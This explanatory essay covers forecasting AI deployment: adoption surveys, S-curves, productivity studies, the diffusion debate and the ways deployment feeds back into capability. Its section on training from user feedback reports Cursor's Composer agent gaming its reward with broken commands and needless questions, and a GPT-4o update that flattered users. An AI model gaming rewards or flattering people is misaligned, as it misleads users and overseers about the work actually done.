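A single laboratory can resolve a capability forecast by building a system that passes a test, but a forecast that half of all firms will use AI depends on millions of separate decisions, most of them by people who have never looked at a benchmark. Forecasters of deployment therefore work mainly from surveys of users, estimates of how much work AI could do at a profit, and the history of earlier technologies. They also have to account for the fact that the share of firms using AI can't exceed 100%, whereas a time horizon can keep doubling.

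### An S-curve for US firms

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as the last holdouts decide. The usual formula for this S-shaped pattern is the logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling that the share approaches, r is the speed of adoption, and t₀ is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling. Rearranging gives

ln(share / (K − share)) = r(t − t₀)

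The right-hand side is a straight line in time, so someone who assumes a ceiling needs only two readings to fit the curve.

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI in any business function. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that about 18% did in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. With a ceiling of 100%, the left-hand side is ln(18/82) = −1.52 at the first date and ln(22/78) = −1.27 at the second. It rose by 0.25 in eight months, or 0.376 a year. It equals zero when half of firms use AI. At that rate, this takes another 1.27/0.376 = 3.4 years, so the forecast date is around the end of 2029.

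Other curves through the same two readings give different dates. The share of firms using AI reaches half in March 2031 if it keeps rising by six percentage points a year, or in the spring of 2029 if it keeps growing by the same percentage each year. Lowering the ceiling of the logistic curve can change the date even more.

| Assumed ceiling | Half of all firms use AI |
|---|---|
| 100% | End of 2029 |
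| 80% | March 2030 |
| 60% | April 2031 |
| 55% | April 2032 |
| 50% or less | Never |

A forecaster can't tell from the two readings which row is right, because a logistic curve with any ceiling above 22% can pass through both exactly. More readings would help only a little until growth starts to slow, so the forecaster has to judge the ceiling from what firms do. A plumber who works alone, for example, may never need AI, or he may soon have it in his invoicing software without thinking of himself as a user.

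The readings are also rounded. With a 100% ceiling, the date would be November 2030 if the true shares were 18.4% and 21.6%, and April 2029 if they were 17.6% and 22.4%. The rise between the readings was also uneven. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use hovered between 17% and 20% from December to early May.

The Census Bureau also has an older series, but it used a different question until November 2025. That question asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", which leaves out a firm that uses AI only for its marketing or accounts. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share of adopters on the old question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, while the curve fitted above implies growth of only about 40% a year at the low levels of that time. Either adoption has slowed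 or answers to the two questions follow different curves, and joining the series would hide this discrepancy.

Asking firms about their plans may be a better way to forecast adoption over the next few months. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June matched this (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms surveyed around the turn of the year then expected a rate of 22% within six months. The July rate was 22%. Two accurate forecasts are a short record. Still, managers probably know whether their firm has already budgeted for an AI system, although they are unlikely to know what it will do in 2029.

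### What counts as using AI

Surveys from roughly the same period give adoption rates between 18% and nearly 90%, because they cover different people and measure different things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses the Census survey and gives one rate that counts every firm equally and another that weights firms by number of employees. Data on individuals come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* and the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The highest rate comes from the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, as reported in ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*.

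| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI in at least one function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| US adults who use generative AI outside work | Nov 2025 | 50% |
| People in the US who use it for either purpose | May 2026 | 62% |
| McKinsey respondents whose organization regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 | Almost 90% |

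The weighted rate for firms is higher because large firms adopt more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% use AI. But 57% of all adopters use it in three or fewer business functions. A bank whose marketing staff write advertisements with a chatbot counts as much in these adoption rates as one that has rebuilt its lending around AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known case for slow diffusion, think most talk of rapid adoption confuses access with use. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently only 200 million a year later. Extending the first two months in a straight line would have given 700 million. They also report that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking"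 models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

Forecasts of deployment also need to distinguish what people use AI for. In an American Medical Association survey, a majority of doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, so a forecast about AI in medical diagnosis should start from the 12%.

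In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan uses the share of working hours assisted by generative AI to estimate its effect on labor productivity. When about 40% of US adults used generative AI, it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which he converts into a gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that an assisted hour produces 25% more than an unassisted one. These shares are out of date, but the same calculation works with newer ones. If AI assisted with 18% of working hours, the share that the expert panel mentioned earlier expected by 2030, the same 25% would raise labor productivity by 4.5%.

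McKinsey's survey, run in May and June 2026 and published in August, shows that AI use deepened but the share of respondents reporting an effect on profits did not grow. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organizations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. The share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. Scaling is still rare in any one part of a business. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts the share of respondents scaling agents at 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

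The online survey reached 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked for organizations above the $1 billion line. Their employers aren't a random sample of the world's firms, which probably explains much of the gap between the survey's 90% and the Census Bureau's 18%. Year-to-year changes are more informative than the levels, although different people may have answered each time. Respondents also have to judge for themselves whether AI affected earnings, and few firms run the comparisons needed to find out.

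Someone who forecasts deployment needs at least three numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of every 100 small firms in Germany subscribe to tax software with AI in 2030, 30 use it every month, and 10 file returns that no accountant has redone. Subscriptions could have doubled from 30 to 60 in a year because a software company added AI to a product that firms already had, while the number of firms filing such returns stayed at 10. Fitting an S-curve to subscriptions and using it to forecast when accountants' hours will fall would give a date many years too early.

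### Acemoglu's chain of estimates

Economists who want the effect on the whole economy usually start from tasks. The best-known estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It concerns total factor productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the calculation, an application of a result called Hulten's theorem, roughly as

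productivity gain ≈ share of tasks exposed × share profitable to automate × labor's share of costs × saving per task

Acemoglu counted about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, as exposed to AI. He assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. He put the average saving in labor costs at 27%, based on experiments with professional writers and customer-support workers. Labor makes up a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so the estimated productivity gain is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.55 × 0.27, or about 0.7% over the decade. He thought even this might be too high, because later AI would have to take on tasks harder to learn than those in the experiments.

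The formula is transparent, but errors in its factors multiply. If exposure, profitability and the saving per task were each one and a half times as high as Acemoglu assumed, the gain would be 2.3%. The 23% figure for profitability is probably the weakest factor. It comes from work by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, and whether a bakery can afford a camera system to inspect loaves is a poor guide to whether it can afford a chatbot. The figure also depends on prices, which fall over time.

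The 4.5% estimate based on working hours assumes nearly the same saving per task as Acemoglu's 0.7% estimate, 25% instead of 27%. Most of the difference between the two results comes from how much work AI touches, which is 18% of hours in the first estimate and 4.6% of the economy in Acemoglu's. Much of the rest comes from labor's share of costs. Disagreements about AI's economic effect over a decade are thus often about deployment, even among people who agree on how much AI helps its users.

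Other estimates use the same framework with different inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. This threshold makes the estimate sensitive to small improvements in AI, because a job becomes exposed when the share of its activities that AI could automate rises from 49% to 51%.

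*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects but leaves out the most important ones. The objection is fair if we read 0.7% as a forecast of AI's total effect, because a formula for savings on existing tasks omits new discoveries, such as a drug that nobody would otherwise have found. The number is easier to defend as an estimate of what current tools save in current jobs. Researchers have since measured the saving per task more than any other factor in the formula.

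### What productivity studies found

In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks from their project, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

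The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Tasks instead took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterward, the programmers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Productivity forecasts based on users' own reports are likely to have errors of this size.

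The trial covered highly skilled people working in code they knew extremely well, where an assistant has least to add. Becker and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings or predict how later models will perform. An earlier trial at Google found the opposite effect. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers the same complex task and found that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. The researchers chose the task, so it was new to all the engineers, and AI may help more with unfamiliar code.

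METR (2026) repeated its trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial missed people and tasks that would have shown it. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. These problems get worse as people find AI more useful. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier.

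Both trials timed single tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub to see how much of the gain in coding speed carries through to finished software. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. They checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and that adopting ordinary coding tools didn't produce the same pattern.

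| Measure | Increase after adopting all three kinds of AI tool |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of code changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

The three kinds of tool are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The contrast was sharpest for the second kind, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of newly launched apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but there isn't enough data to tell which.

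The study is observational, and matching on past activity can't fully correct for the possibility that programmers adopt a new tool because they are about to start a large project. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where many of the gains may be. But the decline from code to releases appears for every generation of tool, and a flaw that inflated all the measures equally wouldn't produce it.

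Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code before a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up very poorly for a lack of the other. In a simplified version with two stages of equal weight,

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code rises by 180% and the amount of human review stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even an infinite amount of code would raise output by only 26%. But if code rises by 180% and AI also lets people review twice as much, output rises by 127%.

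The equal weights are invented, so we shouldn't read much into how close 24% is to the 30% that Demirer and colleagues observed. The formula still suggests, as an S-curve would not, that the economic effect of AI can stay small while models improve enormously, and then jump when they improve at the one step that held everything else back. Programmers who see little effect from faster coding in 2026 can't conclude that the next improvement will also have little effect.

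### Speed limits and the electric factory

Narayanan and Kapoor generalize from such bottlenecks. They distinguish between invention, which produces new methods such as language models; innovation, which turns methods into products; and diffusion. They divide diffusion into early adoption by individuals and the slower adaptation of organizations and laws. In his slides, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and limits on speed.

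| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Unreliable models, and the last details of a working product |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
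| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Reorganizing firms, changing laws and norms |

On this view, a better model speeds up only part of the process. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capability keeps improving quickly, so a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more confident in their thesis. They mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it are plain. They also argue that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier software has already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints keep the slow steps slow.

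Their main historical precedent is electricity. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) is the classic account of why electric power took so long to raise productivity. Around 1900, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many owners first replaced a steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and engineers could arrange a factory around the flow of work. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam was also slow, raising productivity noticeably only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small part of the economy.

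If we put the two electricity figures into the logistic formula, r is about 0.15 a year. The Census readings gave 0.376 for AI, a rate two and a half times as high, but they count any firm that uses AI at all, while the electricity figures measure the share of work that electric motors did. The share of working hours that AI assists would be a closer comparison, and on Narayanan's figures it was lower than the share electric motors had reached by 1900.

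Reorganization can even make a technology look harmful at first. Suppose a company with 100 employees sells $10 million of services a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. A year later, all 100 are back at their usual work, using the new procedures, and sales reach $12 million. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 33%, although the true gain is 20%. Statisticians miss the value of the redesign in the first year and overstate growth in the second. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve.

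The J-curve is a good reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that AI has failed. But it can also be used to explain away any weak figure, since they all fit the first part of the curve. Anyone who relies on it should be able to point to firms that are spending heavily on training and redesign now, and say by when their output should rise. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes productivity effects as measurable in narrow tasks and the evidence for the whole economy as still "early and mixed", which both optimists and skeptics would have predicted.

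Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, but they decline to describe particular years. Their central claim, which they call almost tautological, is only that AI's effects on society pass through a long chain of steps that people can influence. The framework is therefore much more useful for listing what could delay adoption than for predicting when it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start to improve themselves.

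### Whether slow uptake reveals missing capability

A company in 2026 can usually get a new AI model over the internet the same day it wants one, whereas a factory owner in 1900 who wanted electric power had to buy motors, wire the building and often wait for a power line. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI products reach users almost instantly, but they think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, because learning and reorganizing still take time. They suggest that adoption feels rapid because people now have to decide about every new AI feature as soon as they hear of it, whereas computers were for years too expensive to consider buying.

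Their opponents expect capability itself to remove the remaining delays. A sufficiently capable system could read a firm's documents, connect itself to the firm's software, and train the staff who work with it. Programmers who work with agents have already seen a little of this. But the companies that build the models have begun sending their own staff to help with deployment. OpenAI's engineers work directly with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, which suggests that its systems still need people to install them.

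The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel carried the argument further in late 2025. He thinks that people blame slow diffusion to avoid admitting that the models lack important abilities. Firms hire human workers all the time, although recruiting is slow and a bad hire is costly. He argues that an AI that could do an employee's job would be easier to take on than a person, because it could absorb a company's files within minutes and the firm could copy it once it had learned the work. Patel infers that firms aren't hiring such AI workers in large numbers because they don't exist yet.

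This argument is persuasive for a complete substitute for an employee, but less so for a tool that does part of a job, because someone still has to rearrange the other part. For example, if people have to review code because models make too many mistakes, the review bottleneck in software is a missing capability, and better models will remove it. But if they review it because a customer's contract requires a human signature, the bottleneck will remain until someone rewrites the contract.

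Radiology is a harder case for Patel. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, apparently not because anyone has identified something radiologists do better than AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. Patel could answer that the tests cover only reading scans, not the rest of a radiologist's work, so the missing ability is one nobody has measured. Both may be right. Either way, a forecaster who treated reading scans as the whole job would have been wrong.

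When a system has to be proven safe, it is hard to tell whether a delay comes from limited capability or slow deployment. *Lab vs. Life* compares Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for 20 years and require painstaking field trials, with AlphaZero, which surpassed every human at chess after three hours of playing against itself. Developers have to show that a car is safe on real roads, which takes time even if the car is already good enough. Until the trials end, nobody knows whether the car needs improvement or only more testing. Even *AI is not normal technology*, a reply that rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's label, agrees with them that AI diffuses slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

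Adoption rates alone can't settle the dispute, since either a missing capability or a slow organization can keep them low. Comparing use before and after a single change is more informative. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose automatically when a question needed a thinking model, and use of these models rose sharply. Users had been able to choose thinking models for nearly a year, which means the product was responsible for much of the earlier low use. If use rises after a new model arrives in an unchanged product, that suggests missing capability had limited it. Demirer and colleagues also find some evidence of this, as the effects on programmers' activity tracked the dates of major model launches.

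The programmers in METR's first trial faced none of the usual barriers to using AI. They had the tools and a short training session, they could ignore AI when it didn't help, and no manager or law restricted them. They were still slower with AI. This suggests that early-2025 models lacked something those tasks required, although 56% of the programmers had never used Cursor before and may have needed more practice. By early 2026, so many programmers refused to work without AI that METR could no longer run the trial properly. It is difficult to attribute such a fast change to firms reorganizing, because the participants were working on their own projects.

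Suppose that in 2028 software matches qualified accountants on a fixed set of tax returns, but two years later few small German firms rely on it. The forecaster who predicted that half of them would by 2036 should find out what happens to the returns the software prepares. If accountants correct serious errors in one in five, the test was too easy, and she should tie her adoption date to later models. If they change almost nothing but still charge for checking, the delay comes from trust, liability or the law, and she should keep her capability forecast and ask what would lead firms to stop paying for the check.

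## How deployment feeds back into capability

If few small German firms rely on AI tax software in 2030, its developers will sell less. They will also have fewer records of how people use it and less reason to train their next model on tax returns. The claim that deployment depends on capability but not the reverse holds only if these losses don't affect what later models can do. Developers can also use their models to build better ones, which doesn't require customers.

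### Money from sales and from investors

A developer pays for chips, data and researchers with money from customers or investors, so a model that sells well helps pay for its successor. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls it self-evident that this already happens inside individual AI companies. It can happen even if AI has no visible effect on the wider economy, because only the company's own revenue has to grow.

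The most recent revenue figures come from unnamed sources. They appear in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). An earlier figure, in Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), comes from OpenAI's finance chief. Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* relays a Financial Times count of the companies' spending plans.

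| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | Over $20 billion | Its finance chief |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue, July 2026 | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $725 billion | Company plans |

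If the 2026 figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined sales of about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of what the four cloud companies plan to spend. The comparison is rough, because the cloud companies also build for their own products and other customers, and a data center earns money for years. Still, current sales of AI models can't be paying for most of this construction. The cloud companies are funding most of it with other money because they expect AI sales to grow.

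OpenAI's spending commitments also ran far ahead of its sales. In November 2025, Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, almost nine times the company's annualized revenue at the time and 2.5 times the annualized revenue Axios reported ten months later. OpenAI can renegotiate these commitments, so they are closer to a plan than to money spent. The $100 billion in the title of Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* equals about a year and a half of Anthropic's sales at the rate Reuters reported, though the commitment is presumably spread over several years.

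Cunningham and colleagues write that AI developers finance most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, and that their budgets depend largely on what investors expect. They give no exact split, and revenue growth in 2026 may have raised the share that customers pay. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June, before its shares were publicly traded. At that value, a company can raise about $30 billion by selling 3% of itself. Investors pay such prices because they expect many more people and firms to use AI, so developers can use investors' money to build a more capable model years before the expected deployment happens.

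Sarma and colleagues include capital investment among the inputs for predicting AI progress because it reflects "informed bets" by people risking their own money. This seems right, but investors read the same benchmark trends as forecasters do. A forecaster who extends a trend and then cites high investment as separate confirmation partly counts the same evidence twice.

Investors' expectations can matter more than sales. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch's data that each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. As a hypothetical example, suppose customers pay for 30% of a developer's compute and investors pay for 70%. If sales halve and investors don't react, the developer can afford 15% less compute, and its next model scores about one point lower, which is about four weeks of progress at 14 points a year. If investors take the lost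 sales as a warning and also halve their contribution, the model scores 4.5 points lower, which is nearly four months of progress.

Money from deployment can take a long time to affect capability. According to Sozai's summary, Anthropic has to forecast customer demand well ahead because it waits a long time for the computing power it orders. If this secondhand account is accurate, a deployment forecast made inside the company helps determine how much compute its researchers will have later. A developer that expected too many customers would have spare chips, which it could use for research until it had trouble paying for them. Deployment that fell short of the forecast might therefore speed up capability progress for a few months and slow it down afterward.

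Public opposition to AI can also interrupt investment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Economist report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and that projects canceled over three years were worth $85 billion. That sum is about an eighth of what the four cloud companies plan to spend in 2026 alone, so the cancellations have probably not slowed the leading AI developers much so far.

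### Training on what users accept

People who use a model also produce data that can improve it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the underlying model on whether people accept these suggestions. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

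0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so training pushes the model to show a suggestion only if it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. (The reward Cursor really uses also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to others.)

Cursor's method for training Tab needs data from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor has to give the new version to users and record which suggestions they accept before it can update the model again. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Deployment is a step in training Tab, so the claim that influence runs only from capability to deployment is false for this model.

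The gain in capability is harder to judge. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and dismiss 49 instead of 70. The model got better mainly at withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. Programmers will appreciate this, but it might not raise the model's score on a programming test.

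Cursor later trained Composer, its programming agent, on live use as well, because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. It produced a new version every five hours. According to a summary by daily.dev, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to collect rewards without doing the work. It issued broken commands, which kept it from being penalized for bad results, and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

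A much larger failure of this kind happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as ones for correct, safe or helpful answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

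Giving user ratings more weight in the reward can make training favor flattery, even if users' tastes don't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest criticism of someone's business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 10% of the reward and the main signal the rest, the honest answer gets 0.76 and the flattering one 0.63. If ratings make up 40%, the honest answer gets 0.64 and the flattering one 0.72.

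OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on a Friday and began to withdraw it the following Monday. The update had done well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

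These cases are strong evidence that user data can change a model's behavior within hours or days, but weak evidence that it raises general capability, since the measured gains are small and the GPT-4o update made the model worse. Cursor also built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot, so Cursor's own training refined a model that already had broad abilities.

User data could still become more important. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. But much of that data comes from better filtering of existing text and from training tasks that developers build or buy. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any public estimates of what developers spend on data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement depends on having customers.

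### Work that sells and work that is easy to check

Customers also give developers a reason to train some abilities, such as programming, over others. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that programming accounted for about 44% of Claude traffic through other companies' software and 36% of use in Anthropic's own app. A later edition of the study, described in Anthropic's *Economic Research*, found that most of the tasks people concentrated on were still related to coding.

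Programming is in high demand and the models are good at it, but the demand may not be why they are good. People may use Claude for code because it is already good at code. Programming is also unusually easy to train, because a computer can run a program and check the result without a person. Separating the effect of demand from the effect of easy checking requires looking at abilities that are easy to check but hard to sell, or the reverse. The table compares some abilities on which there is evidence. The two middle columns are rough judgments, and the time horizons are those METR reported in 2025.

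| Ability | Easy to check | In commercial demand | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Yes | High | Rapid progress |
| Contest mathematics | Yes | Low | Horizons similar to those for software |
| Operating a computer by sight | Partly | High | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter |
| Communication style | No | High | Developers train it deliberately |

Models improved at contest mathematics about as fast as at programming, although few customers pay for solved contest problems. This is evidence that easy checking matters, though developers may have other reasons to care about mathematics, including prestige and the hope that it makes models better at reasoning in general. Progress on operating a computer by sight has been slow, even though an assistant that could use any office program would presumably sell well, which suggests that demand alone isn't enough for fast progress.

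Developers' work on communication style is evidence that they respond to demand as well as to what is easy to check. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 to communicate better and to put a suitable amount of effort into each task, qualities that it says matter in real use but that existing benchmarks capture poorly. OpenAI had earlier released five major updates to GPT-4o within a year that focused on personality and helpfulness.

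Specialized models show the effect of demand most directly. In an interview published by Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks argue that a model can store only a limited amount in its parameters, and that using all of that capacity for software engineering makes the model better at the work and cheaper to run. They have a commercial interest in the argument, but Cursor did build its model this way, and it skipped the slow first stage of training by starting from an open model. Cursor's decision to serve programmers therefore affected, within one product cycle, what its model could do.

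Together, these few cases tentatively suggest that how easily results can be checked largely determines where fast progress is possible, and that demand influences which of the possible improvements developers pursue. A better test would compare a developer's spending on training tasks in several fields before and after sales in one of them jumped, but developers haven't published such figures.

Demand probably affects forecasts of particular abilities more than forecasts of general capability. If German firms start buying AI tax software in large numbers, a developer has a reason to build thousands of practice returns, which are fairly easy to check because an expert can prepare the correct answers in advance. Software could then match accountants on a test of tax returns a year or more earlier than it otherwise would. A general capability index might hardly change, since tax returns would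 be at most a small part of it. A forecaster who expects software to match accountants in 2028 should therefore ask who would pay for the practice returns before then.

### What Anthropic's index measures

Developers can use AI to speed up their own research even if they don't sell that AI to anyone. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, at AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

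By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, it led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

According to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic admits there is no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. If the Claude models that did the rating tend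 to overstate what Claude does, the index would be too high, and nobody outside the company can easily check.

The rise from under 1% to 26% also exaggerates how suddenly things changed. A task counts toward the 26% only once it passes from "collaborates" to "leads". If Claude had been just below that line on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose the percentages refer to working time, and Claude makes the work it leads four times as fast and the work on which it collaborates 1.5 times as fast. Research that used to take 100 days would take about 59 (26/4 + 65/1.5 + 9), a 1.7-fold speedup. Even if Claude did the 26% it leads instantly, that alone would make research only 35% faster.

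Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is consistent with this, but its uncertainty interval also includes a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

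Outsiders can't do much to settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have produced agreement.

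Other measures from inside the company have similar problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses several to argue that AI is speeding up AI development. One of them, as Tom's Hardware describes it, measures how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But a program can check the result automatically, and models do best on that sort of task.

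Another measure compares the next research step that a model proposes with the one a person took. Mythos Preview's step was better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments at which the person's choice left room for improvement, which favors the models. The rise is probably more informative than either number alone. Tom's Hardware also notes that Anthropic doesn't separate gains due to using AI in research from gains due to more compute, more data and human ideas.

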